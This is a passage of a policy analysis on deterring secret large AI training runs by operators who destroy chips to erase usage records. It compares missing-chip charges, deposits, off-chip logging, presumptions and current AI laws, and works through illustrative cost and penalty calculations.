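The operator has to account for the 69 million chip-hours of the base-case run. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, an illustrative figure, the run would use 32 megawatts continuously for 90 days. A power meter would show that the chips were busy, which would contradict any declaration that they were idle.

A more careful operator would claim that the chips had been doing permitted work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing measured power use with the computing the declared work should have required, and re-running parts of that work to check it. This method still has unsolved technical problems, and an operator might hide some of the difference by exaggerating its lawful work. To hide an entire 10²⁶ FLOP run, it would have to falsify the history of almost a third of the fleet.

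Usage reports make it harder to invent a chip's history afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed, anonymized reports while the work is going on, and that later inspections should match those reports. One version sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip is doing undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. These reports would survive the chip's destruction, as would usage records sent to a server.

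Purchase records and accounts would mostly provide evidence of the loss and seldom reveal a training run. Replacement chips would appear in the registry, and the operator would have to record the missing hardware as a loss. The dates of these records can still be important. An order for 32,000 replacements placed before the supposed accident would be strong evidence that the operator had planned it.

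### From missing chips to a proven run

A verifier that counts the chips will almost always notice the loss, but r is the chance of proving that the run took place. The loss is evidence of a run, and it is stronger evidence if honest operators rarely lose that many chips. Suppose that each year one operator in 1,000 loses a third of its chips by accident, and one in 100 destroys that share to hide a run. About 91 percent of these losses would then be cover-ups. If only one operator in 1,000 destroyed chips to hide a run, the share would be 50 percent. Either figure justifies an investigation, but a court might not accept even 91 percent as proof against a particular company.

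The verifier could lower the standard of proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has a precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that the rules can also make the refusal itself a violation. Extending this presumption to missing chips would raise r sharply, at the risk of punishing operators who really did lose their chips in a fire.

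Without such a presumption, r depends on separate sources of evidence. The table combines illustrative chances that each source alone would prove the run. It treats the sources as independent and assumes that no inspector read a chip in time.

| Source of proof | Weak verification | Base case | Strong verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and informants | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Power and usage reports | 3% | 7% | 20% |
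| Surviving chips, accounts and the model itself | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Combined (r) | about 0.1 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |

The low end applies to a disciplined company with few insiders, facing a verifier that has little besides the registry. The high end requires well-funded rewards, power meters and usage reports that the operator cannot revise later. Values above 0.5 are possible, but a rule-maker should not rely on them until someone has tested these methods against an operator trying to deceive the verifier. A government that controls its own staff and data centers could push r below 0.1.

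The sources of evidence may also fail together. An operator that keeps its staff silent is probably careful with its meters and accounts too, so the true probability could be lower than the combined figure. The base-case value of 0.2 is reasonable for setting penalties, provided they would still deter if the true probability were 0.1.

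## How large the penalties must be

In the base case, a charge of $18,750 for each missing chip would be just enough to deter the hidden run. Without that charge, the penalty for a run proven despite the destruction would have to reach $6 billion, almost three times the $2.11 billion needed if operators could not destroy their chips. The new state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois allow fines of $1 million to $3 million, and none makes a missing chip a violation.

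### Three ways to close the gap

Under the base-case penalties, an operator that destroys its chips has an expected cost of $1.4 billion for a run worth $2 billion. To deter the run, a rule-maker has to add at least $600 million to that cost.

One way is the missing-chip charge, m. Solving the deterrence condition for m gives

m ≥ (B − rK) ÷ n − v

The expected penalty, rK, offsets $600 million of the gain. The remaining $1.4 billion is $43,750 for each of the 32,000 chips. The operator already loses $25,000 in hardware per chip, so the charge must add $18,750 per chip.

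If there is no charge, the concealment penalty has to do all the work:

K ≥ (B − nv) ÷ r = $1.2 billion ÷ 0.2 = $6 billion

The rule-maker could instead keep K at $3 billion and improve the chance of proving the run without the chips. That chance, r, would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each of these measures can be smaller if they are used together. Raising r to 0.3 halves the necessary charge, to $9,375. The charge falls to $6,250 if the whole gain is taken away whenever the verifier proves that the run took place.

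The charge is much less sensitive than K to errors in r. If r is really 0.1, the necessary K doubles to $12 billion, while the charge rises by half, to about $28,100. If r is zero, no concealment penalty deters the operator, but a charge of $37,500 does. Since r is hard to estimate, a charge of about $28,000 is a safer choice than the minimum.

### How the answer depends on the inputs

Each row of the table changes only the inputs listed in it. The charge is calculated with K held at $3 billion, and the last two columns are calculated with no charge.

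| Case | Charge per missing chip | K needed | r needed if K is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $18,750 | $6 billion | 0.40 |
| Gain of $1 billion | none | $1 billion | 0.07 |
| Gain of $5 billion | $112,500 | $21 billion | impossible |
| r of 0.1 | $28,100 | $12 billion | 0.40 |
| r of 0.5 | none | $2.4 billion | 0.40 |
| Chips worth $12,500 | $31,250 | $8 billion | 0.53 |
| Chips worth nothing | $43,750 | $10 billion | 0.67 |
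| 96,000 old A100s worth $2,500 each | $12,100 | $8.8 billion | 0.59 |
| Run of 10²⁵ FLOP, same gain | $412,500 | $9.6 billion | 0.64 |
| Run lasting a year, on 7,900 chips | $152,000 | $9 billion | 0.60 |

The size of the penalties needed depends most on the operator's gain from the run. If the gain is $1 billion, the middle estimate for a commercial operator, the base-case penalties are enough to deter the run. If it is $5 billion, the high estimate, even a very large charge would not be enough by itself, because the operator would leave the records in place and accept an expected penalty of $2.85 billion. The penalty for a run proven from intact records would also have to rise to about $5.3 billion.

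Old chips need a charge because the hardware loss is so small. The charge per A100 is lower than the charge per chip in the base case only because the operator has to destroy three times as many chips. The charges total $1.16 billion, nearly five times what the A100s are worth, compared with three-quarters of the hardware's value in the base case.

The necessary charge is harder to set for small runs because their value may not shrink in proportion to their computing. Developers have sometimes matched a leading model with a fraction of the computing. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP were worth a tenth as much as the base-case run and the concealment penalty were a tenth as large, the charge would again be $18,750 per chip, and one rate would suit runs of any size. If the smaller run were instead worth $1 billion and K stayed at $3 billion, the charge would have to be $100,000 per chip. The $80 million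 hardware loss would add very little to the deterrent. An operator that passed off such a small loss as ordinary wear would still owe the charge.

Under any flat charge, an operator can spread a run over a year, use a quarter of the chips and owe a quarter of the money, as the last row shows. The rule-maker can respond by basing the charge on how long the missing chips could have been running since the fleet's last clean inspection. In the base case, the part of the gain that the expected penalty does not cover is about $486 per chip per day. The charge for each chip would be $18,750 if it went missing 90 days after a clean inspection, $62,500 after 180 days and about $152,000 after a year. Below about 51 days the charge would be zero, which would give operators a reason to ask for inspections.

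### What existing laws punish

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would apply to a run slightly larger than the base case. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not cap the size of a run or require approval before it starts. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

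*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It penalizes large developers for missing or deficient documents, false statements about risk, unreported incidents and failing to follow their own frameworks. A developer that used a hidden model internally might violate its framework or make a false statement about its compliance. Destroying the chips would not violate the act, which requires no records on them.

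New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, punishes nearly the same failures. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), failing to file one or to correct false information costs $1,000 a day, or $90,000 over a 90-day run. But the statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, so a developer that had filed it correctly could carry out a hidden run without making it false.

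The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same maximum fines and daily penalty, and adds a fine for failing to have an independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but has no similar rule for hardware. The audit covers compliance with the safety framework and does not involve counting chips.

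The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The fine applies to intentional or negligent breaches, including misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information and refusals to give it access to a model. An operator that lied about why its chips were missing could therefore be fined if the Commission asked about them and could prove the lie.

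It is less clear whether the European rules cover the run itself. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. But the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so an operator that kept its model for internal research could argue that the duty never applied. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests a stricter reading. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

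In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, or a fixed sum if that is higher. For 32,000 chips at $25,000 each, twice the value is $1.6 billion. The penalties cover unlawful exports and breaches of license terms. They would apply to an operator abroad whose license required it to preserve its chips, but not to an American company that destroyed chips at home, because it would have exported nothing.

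Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code is the federal law that comes closest to covering the destruction of chips to hide a training run. It punishes anyone who knowingly destroys a record, document or tangible object to obstruct a federal matter, including one that has not yet begun. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information. A chip that held a usage record would very likely qualify.

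The statute applies only to federal matters. No federal rule now limits training runs or requires approval for them, so an operator hiding a breach of a state law might fall outside the statute. If Congress passed such a rule, the statute would cover chips destroyed to hide a breach of it, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent. The ordinary maximum fine for a company is $500,000, but federal law also allows a fine of twice the gain from the offense. If a court counted the run's whole value as gain, the fine could reach $4 billion.

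| Law | Maximum for a company in the base case | Per missing chip | Does it reach the destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $31 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $31–94 | No |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | $1 million, then $3 million | $31–94 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.5 billion | $46,900 | Only a false account of it |
| US export controls | $1.6 billion | $50,000 | Only if it breaches a license |
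| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | $500,000, or up to $4 billion | $16–125,000 | Yes, if it obstructs a federal matter |

An operator owes a missing-chip charge for certain but pays these fines only if someone proves a violation, so the per-chip figures are not directly comparable with the charge. With a one-in-five chance of proof, the expected fine under the European maximum is about $9,400 per chip.

Under the penalties in the state laws, an operator would have no reason to destroy its chips. Keeping the records would cost it at most $2.85 million in expected fines, while destroying the hardware would cost $800 million. The European maximum of $1.5 billion is large enough to make the operator destroy the chips but too small to stop the run. If the verifier proves the run from intact records 95 percent of the time, the expected fine is about $1.43 billion. Destroying the chips lowers the operator's total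 expected cost to $1.1 billion, and it still makes $900 million.

A penalty set as a percentage of turnover also works poorly for fast-growing companies, because Article 101 uses turnover from the preceding financial year. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million, while 3 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $2 billion.

### What the charge costs an honest operator

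Some chips go missing without any wrongdoing. Suppose 5 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail in a year and the operator cannot present 2 percent of the failed ones. It would owe the charge on 100 chips, or about $1.9 million. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the fleet would take in about $1.75 billion a year, so the charge would be roughly 0.1 percent of revenue.

The 2 percent is a guess, and the cost depends heavily on it. If a fault that ruined a chip usually made its record unreadable too, the operator might owe the charge on all 5,000 failed chips, or $94 million a year. A strict charge is therefore reasonable only if the memory holding the record can survive when the rest of the chip fails. Engineers would have to show this before a rule-maker set the rate.

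A fire that destroyed 10,000 chips beyond recognition would also be expensive, costing the operator $250 million in hardware and $188 million in charges. If a fleet of this size suffered such a fire once in a century, the charges would average about $1.9 million a year, the same as for routine losses. A large company could bear that or insure against it, but a single fire might bankrupt a small cloud provider with one building.

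The charge would also give honest operators a reason to track broken hardware and get receipts from repair firms, even at a few hundred dollars per chip, because $18,750 would be at stake. Fewer chips would then go missing, and a mass loss would stand out more.

### Strict charges, fault and refunds

The charge could instead apply only to operators that are at fault. That would spare the victim of a fire, but the verifier would again have to prove fault, which is the problem the charge is meant to solve. If the verifier could prove fault in only one case in five, the charge would have to be $93,750 per chip. The total would be $3 billion, the same amount by which K would have to rise without a charge.

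Proving fault is difficult even with good evidence. Sanchirico describes Frank Quattrone, an investment banker who learned of a grand jury investigation and then endorsed an e-mail urging colleagues to "clean up those files." A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2004. The appeals court found the evidence sufficient but overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not required a corrupt intention to impede the investigation. Arthur Andersen's conviction was also overturned because of faulty jury instructions. An operator who could plausibly blame a warehouse fire for the loss of its chips would have at least as good a defense.

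A small free allowance is a cheaper way to protect honest operators. If the first 0.1 percent of the fleet were free, the honest operator with 100 missing chips would pay nothing, and the base-case operator would save the same $1.9 million out of $600 million. A 5 percent allowance would cover all 3,200 chips behind a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also exempt 5,000 of the chips in the base-case run, so the charge on the rest would have to rise to about $22,200 per chip. Unused allowances should expire each year, since an operator could otherwise save them up and use them all on one run.

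Refunds are safe when a lost chip turns up with a readable record, because the verifier then has the evidence back. Refunds for accidents are riskier because an operator could stage one. If an operator that did so had a 30 percent chance of a refund, the charge would need to be about $26,800 to have the same effect. The rule-maker could still offer refunds for accidents if it required the operator to prove its case and raised the charge to offset undetected fraud. An honest operator with good records would recover most of what it paid.

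The best combination is probably a strict charge for missing chips with a very small allowance, and a refund if the operator can produce the chip or prove what happened to it. This is somewhat unfair to the few honest operators who will lose both their chips and the proof. But the charges for routine losses are modest, and the alternative is a penalty that the verifier can seldom collect.

### When the operator cannot pay

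A company can't lose more than it has. If the verifier could collect at most $2.5 billion from the operator, a concealment penalty of $6 billion would deter no better than one of $2.5 billion. Destroying the chips would have an expected cost of $1.3 billion, and the run would still be profitable. To deter the run, the missing-chip charge would have to rise to about $27,300, assuming the operator paid the charge first and the remainder was available for the penalty.

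Limited liability can also reduce the operator's hardware loss. An operator might put its chips in a subsidiary that had borrowed 70 percent of their value, with no guarantee from the parent. If the parent destroyed the chips and let the subsidiary fail, it would lose $240 million and the lenders would lose $560 million. Bankruptcy also makes fines harder to collect, because lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first from those assets, and in an American liquidation a fine that does not compensate anyone for a loss ranks behind ordinary unsecured debts. A rule-maker should therefore make the parent company liable for charges on any chips it controls.

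Deposits avoid the problem because the verifier already holds the money. The owner would pay a deposit when a chip entered the registry and get it back once an inspector had read the record and confirmed the chip's retirement. If the owner sold the chip, the buyer would take over the deposit. The deposit would stay the same as the chip lost value, so it would work well for old hardware. An owner with a $2,500 chip and an $18,750 deposit would have a strong incentive to return the chip for inspection.

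*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits for a related problem. A company that trains a model for a client puts up a deposit and loses it if a random check shows that it departed from the agreed procedure. The deposit must cover the training cost avoided, the auditors' pay and any private benefit from cheating. The chance of catching a cheat must also exceed the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, which stayed below 0.5 percent for single checks under fixed training settings. A deposit on chips easily meets that second condition, because the base-case operator would lose the deposit on every chip it destroyed, while the honest operator described above would lose it on one chip in a thousand each year.

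However, deposits tie up money. Deposits of $18,750 on each of 100,000 chips total $1.9 billion. If the operator could have earned 4 percentage points more on that money elsewhere, it would lose $75 million a year, about 40 times the expected charge on its missing chips. A pooled deposit of $600 million would cover 32,000 missing chips and cost $24 million a year. The verifier could also exempt companies with plenty of assets and require full deposits only from those that might be unable to pay.

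Insurance would help honest operators with rare disasters, but it can also defeat the purpose of the charge. If a policy covered both the hardware and the charge unless someone proved the run, the base-case operator would pay only when caught, and its expected cost would fall from $2 billion to $880 million. The rules could prohibit insurance of the charge or leave a large share of each loss with the operator. If they allowed such policies, they should require insurers to share the findings of any investigation with the verifier, which might raise r.

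### Personal liability of executives

A prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets. Suppose an executive would personally gain $20 million from the hidden run, through shares and bonuses, and the chance of conviction is one in five. The run would not be worth the risk to anyone who would give up more than $100 million to avoid prison. Many people would, so threatening one executive with prison may deter the run as effectively as several billion dollars in company fines.

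The threat of prison has weaknesses too. Prosecutors need stronger proof to convict a person than a regulator needs to fine a company, so the chance of conviction is probably below r. Executives who face prison also have more reason to hide their own part in the destruction, and they control much of the evidence. A company might arrange for a junior manager to take the blame.

Requiring a senior executive to certify the cause of any large loss of chips would reduce some of these problems. The verifier could bring a case by proving the statement false, without proving that the training run took place. The executive would also have a reason to ask questions before signing. The fines in the state laws apply only to the developer, not to its managers. The New York and Illinois acts also rule out private lawsuits, so shareholders and competitors could not use them to sue the people responsible.

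### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Many competition authorities reduce or cancel the fine for a cartel member that reports the cartel. *Keep to sustain or keep to exploit?* (Agisilaou, 2012) models two firms that must decide whether to keep the evidence of their collusion. The authority can convict them without the evidence but is more likely to succeed with it. Agisilaou finds that firms are more inclined to keep the evidence when they can exchange it for leniency.

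Part of that result does not carry over to chips, because firms in the model also need the documents to run the cartel, which may collapse without them. A usage record does not help an operator train or sell a model, so the only reasons to keep it are leniency and the value of the hardware. The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of larger fines. According to the abstract, firms are more likely to destroy the evidence when profits are high relative to the fine, but according to the introduction, they are more likely to keep it. The chip model matches the introduction, because the operator destroys its chips only once the penalty is large.

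The reduced penalty must fall within a narrow range. It must be at least as large as the gain, or the operator could profit from the run even after reporting itself, and lower than the expected cost of destroying the chips, or the operator would not report. With a charge of exactly $18,750, both limits are $2 billion and there is no room for a discount. With a charge of $30,000, the expected cost of destruction rises to about $2.36 billion. A reduced penalty of $2.2 billion would then still deter the run, and an operator that had gone ahead anyway would do better to confess than to destroy its chips.

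Full amnesty makes sense only for others involved in the run. If eight companies shared it, as they might to keep each one's losses small, the first to report could go free while the other seven paid. Each company would then have to worry that another would report first. In Agisilaou's model, the first firm to report escapes the fine, and two that report together each expect to pay half. The same offer could extend to contractors who removed the servers. An operator that acted alone has no partner who might report it, so amnesty would let it keep the gain.

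### Whether governments would impose such penalties

A common objection to very large penalties is that legislatures do not enact them and courts do not apply them, and the recent history of AI law gives this some support. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that bill's penalties as up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the base-case run, which uses $139 million of rented chip time, those maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million.

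These laws regulate paperwork and safety procedures, so their fines are weak evidence of what a legislature would accept for secretly breaking a limit on training. Governments have also raised penalties quickly after scandals. Sanchirico writes that Congress broadened obstruction law in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, and that the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for serious cases six months later.

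A $6 billion penalty would be four times the European maximum for a company with turnover of $50 billion. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. Deterrence depends on the penalty an operator expects to pay. If the operator believed a court would cut a $3 billion penalty to $1.5 billion, the missing-chip charge would have to rise from $18,750 to about $28,100.

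A charge per missing chip that is below the chip's price is easier to defend in court than a fine of several billion dollars, but it can't replace a serious penalty for the run itself. If that penalty were only $1 million, the operator would leave the records on its chips and pay. If the operator had to forfeit its full gain from the run, a fine of about $105 million would deter it from leaving the records, and a charge of about $24,300 per missing chip would deter it from destroying the chips. If the verifier could recover only half of the gain, the fine would have to be about $1.1 billion.

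## Rules that make destruction useless

A rule-maker can leave the penalties unchanged and ensure that the evidence survives if the chips are destroyed. In the base case, storing copies of the usage records elsewhere would deter the run at the $3 billion penalty even if the copies worked only 27 percent of the time. Where the copies fail, it can also help to require supervised disposal of chips and to presume that missing chips were used in a forbidden run.

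### Lowering the return on concealment

Sanchirico calls this the "technological approach" and compares it to steel vaults and steering-wheel locks, which make theft harder without changing the sentence for it. Suppose an offender faces a $1 million sanction, so that each percentage point off the chance of detection is worth $10,000. Spending $11,000 on concealment that lowers the chance by ten points saves the offender $89,000 on balance. If investigators change their methods so that the same spending lowers it by only one point, the offender won't bother. The violation then costs the offender $89,000 more than before, which also deters some people from committing it.

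This approach doesn't penalize concealment, so it doesn't give offenders a reason to hide the cover-up as well. Sanchirico argues that courts already rely on it more than on prosecutions for perjury or obstruction. For example, witnesses have to answer questions from memory without seeing them in advance, which makes coaching less useful, and prosecutors offer deals to accomplices who cooperate.

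More detection work doesn't always help, though. In another of Sanchirico's examples, a witness's answers would raise the chance of a sanction by ten percentage points, but $5,000 of coaching would cancel the effect, so calling the witness only gives the offender a reason to pay for coaching. Extra inspections after a hidden run have the same flaw. Inspecting 60 chips instead of ten would raise q from 0.95 to about 0.97, but an operator that destroyed its chips would eliminate that gain along with the rest of q. At a $3 billion penalty, the extra inspections would make destruction worth $60 million more to the operator.

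To discourage destruction, the verifier has to narrow the gap between q and r. The base-case operator pays $800 million to remove 75 points, each worth $30 million. Destruction would cost more than it saves if it removed fewer than 27 points, which happens when r is about 0.68 or higher. The run stops being profitable at a lower r, 0.4. Between those two values, an operator that overestimated its gain and went ahead with the run would still destroy the chips.

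Better evidence also reduces the penalty that a legislature has to accept. Deterring the run takes a penalty of $2.11 billion at an r of 0.57, the same as if destruction were impossible, and $6 billion at an r of 0.2. But a $3 billion penalty would not deter a run worth $5 billion, however good the evidence.

Sanchirico concedes that the approach costs public money and that more surveillance creates more opportunities for abuse. Prosecuting cover-ups is expensive too, because prosecutors must prove a separate act, often through different witnesses, and usually wrongful intent. In the Morgan Stanley case, the motions and orders over the bank's obstruction took almost a year.

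### Records that leave the chip

When a chip sends its records to a server, Shavit proposes that the chip sign each hash with a private key and stop working until the server acknowledges receipt. In a run on 32,000 synchronized chips, each taking a snapshot about once every ten days, a chip takes a snapshot every 27 seconds on average. Because the other chips must wait for any chip that stops, an operator that cut the connection would halt its own run almost immediately.

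By the end of the base-case run, the server would hold about 288,000 hashes, and the verifier needs only one. Let w be the chance that the copies prove the run as well as the records on the chips would have. Then

r = 0.95w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.75w

and r reaches 0.4 when w is 0.27. If the copies worked half the time, a penalty of about $2.11 billion would be enough. Even an unreliable system is valuable, provided that the operator can't tell in advance whether it will fail.

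A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so all the hashes from the base-case run would take up about 9 megabytes and cost almost nothing to send. Pausing the run would cost more. If the whole run waited a tenth of a second for each acknowledgment, it would lose about 0.4 percent of its time, or $500,000 of its $139 million in chip rental. Waiting a full second each time would cost about $5 million. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 percent much more easily than one of 20 percent.

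Operators keep the transcripts that the hashes refer to, and a fire that destroyed the chips could destroy the transcripts too. Shavit's design partly addresses this by making operators report hashes of their transcripts along with the hashes from the chips. Regulators would also need to require a backup at a second site and treat any hash without a matching transcript as a violation. Honest operators could comply with some extra storage.

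Tampering is a more serious weakness, because inspectors can't check a destroyed chip for signs of it. The main clue would be missing reports. A chip in constant use has only a 5 percent chance of sending nothing for 30 days, so if 32,000 chips stopped reporting together, the operator must have switched them off or disabled the reporting. Inspectors could visit those chips first, before anyone could destroy them, and a power meter would show whether they were off.

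Checking for missing records won't catch chips that send false ones. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and an operator could collude on firmware with a hidden way to disable logging, and recommends open-source security hardware that every party can check. Shavit also admits that there is no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need an exemption from logging and the server would have no records from them.

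### Privacy and security objections

Although a hash does not reveal a model's weights or training data, the messages would show when each chip was working. A competitor that obtained them could estimate when a developer started a large run and how many chips it used. An independent body could keep the hashes sealed and open them only for chips that the verifier selected for inspection or that the operator could not present. It could still tell the verifier which chips had stopped sending messages.

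The acknowledgments are also a security risk. Whoever controls the server can stop the chips by withholding acknowledgments, and a server breakdown would halt every large run that depended on it. At $2 an hour per chip, each hour of delay would cost the base-case operator $64,000. A grace period would help, for example by letting chips work for three days without an acknowledgment while they store their hashes. An operator that destroyed the chips straight after a 90-day run would then erase at most the last three days of records.

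Some data centers have no outside connection. For these, Shavit suggests storing the hashes on the chips, but destroying the chips would then destroy the evidence too. If the site had a sealed recorder that an inspector emptied every week, at most a week of records could be lost.

### Destruction under supervision

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with strict rules on chip disposal. Under Article V, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. Governments may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Each government must also submit a register of chip clusters larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and update it at least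 every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for monitoring and inspection. Its members declared 97 production facilities, most of which have since been verifiably destroyed. The United States passed a separate law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the convention, and governments would need similar laws to make Article V binding on private operators.

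The article is meant to keep functional chips from going untracked. It does not require reading a chip's usage record before destroying it, so rule-makers concerned about hidden training runs would have to add that step. Ordinary disposal would then no longer erase the evidence, which matters most for old chips that cost little to destroy.

Suppose that each year 5 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail and another 20 percent are retired. Inspectors would have to read 25,000 chips a year. At Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 25 people, who might cost $5 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the fleet's rental income. Counting every chip but reading only 60 from each large batch would be cheaper. If a tenth of the batch had taken part in a hidden run, the inspectors would still find a record of it more than 99 percent of the time.

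Inspectors in a data center might learn trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. For monitored training runs, they propose supervising and logging access to data, and banning inspectors from removing storage devices. The same precautions would suit chip disposal.

An operator that plans to blame a fire for the loss of its chips will not ask for an inspector, but the rule still gives the verifier a much simpler case, because the lack of a certificate is a violation whatever the chips had been doing. Counting a destroyed chip as a working one does not in itself penalize the owner, so the rule needs a sanction, such as the missing-chip charge. The register can also be up to 90 days out of date when a disaster happens. A duty to report large losses within a day or two would let investigators see the site before anyone cleared it.

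### Presuming that missing chips were used

The verifier could presume that every missing chip had worked at full speed on a single forbidden run since the last check. Over 90 days at its peak speed, an H100 could perform

10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 90 = 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing the limit on a training run by this figure gives the number of missing chips that would trigger the presumption. The table also shows the results for a shorter and a longer interval since the last check. The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

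| Limit (FLOP) | 30 days since last check | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 chips | 130 chips | 32 chips |
| 10²⁵ | 3,860 chips | 1,290 chips | 320 chips |
| 10²⁶ | 38,600 chips | 12,900 chips | 3,170 chips |

These numbers are deliberately harsh, since 12,900 chips running at the base-case speed of 40 percent of peak would perform only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The calculation uses peak speed so that an operator cannot escape the presumption through better engineering, and it counts from the last check so that an operator cannot escape by training more slowly on fewer chips. The base-case operator, with 32,000 chips missing after 90 days, would be presumed to have performed 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

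In the model, the presumption raises r. Suppose that other evidence proves the run 20 percent of the time, as before, and that the presumption holds up in a share u of the remaining cases. Then r = 0.2 + 0.8u, which reaches 0.4 when u is 0.25. The $3 billion penalty would be just enough even if a guilty operator could rebut the presumption in three out of four of those remaining cases.

Sanchirico is skeptical of rules like this. In the Morgan Stanley case, the court first required the bank to prove that it had not assisted a fraud, and later told the jury to take the bank's participation as given. Sanchirico calls such measures "piggyback sanctions" because they punish concealment by making the original penalty more likely. They lead to the same regress as other penalties for concealment, and they are weaker than the penalty they build on. For example, raising the chance of a $500,000 sanction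 from 50 to 90 percent adds only $200,000 to the expected penalty.

The registry weakens this objection, as it does for the missing-chip charge. But the operator could still fabricate a rebuttal, and a penalty for false rebuttals would give it a reason to hide the fabrication. The rules should therefore accept only a few kinds of rebuttal, preferably ones that rest on records held by someone other than the operator.

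### Fairness and rebuttal

Ordinary failures would seldom trigger the presumption. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, the base-case fleet loses about 1,230 chips in 90 days, so even an operator that could present none of the failed chips would be just below the threshold for a 10²⁵ FLOP limit. An operator that lost track of 2 percent of the failed chips would be missing about 25, far fewer than the 130 that would trigger the presumption at the lowest limit in the table.

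An innocent operator that lost 10,000 chips in a large fire would appear to have broken a 10²⁵ FLOP limit, though not a 10²⁶ one, because that many chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. It could then face a $3 billion penalty, 16 times the $188 million it would owe under the missing-chip charge.

The operator should be able to rebut the presumption by showing what the chips had been doing before the loss. Proof of a fire isn't enough, because a fire can follow a hidden run, and the operator may have started it. Off-chip records that match transcripts of lawful work would be direct evidence of how the chips were used. Power readings, cloud customers' bills and recent inspection reports would also help. An honest operator would usually have some of this evidence, and faking it would mean falsifying records in several places.

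Off-chip records would also shorten the unaccounted-for period. With one snapshot every ten days, a chip's last record would be about ten days old on average when the fire broke out. In that time, 10,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ limit, so the presumption would not apply.

Small operators may not keep such careful records, so the verifier should announce in advance which records it will accept. The presumption also suits civil penalties better than criminal trials, where the state normally has to prove guilt. A company that could not explain its missing chips would owe money, but prosecutors would still have to prove the run happened before anyone went to prison.

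### Ships sunk to remove evidence

Destroying expensive equipment to get rid of evidence has precedents at sea. The ship *Thunder* fished for Patagonian toothfish in Antarctic waters without authorization and repeatedly changed its name and flag. Africa Defense Forum's *Complex Laws and Limited Resources* (2019) describes a Spanish owner operating through a shell company in Panama. Vessels from the conservation group Sea Shepherd pursued the ship for 110 days, until it sank off São Tomé and Príncipe in April 2015. A court there found that the crew had sunk it on purpose because they feared capture, according to Fox News' *African island nation convicts 3 crew of illegal fishing boat*.

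Some of the evidence survived because activists boarded the ship as it sank. An account published by COLTO, an association of legal toothfish operators, credits the convictions to the careful handover of this evidence. Pew's *International Cooperation Leads to Illegal Fishing Conviction of Captain, Crew* (2015) reports that the captain and two engineers each received about three years in prison, with fines totaling $17 million. But Van Weltzen (2017), in *São Tomé and Príncipe*, points out that none of the convictions was for the fishing itself. São Tomé was not the ship's flag state and had not joined the agreements that protect the toothfish.

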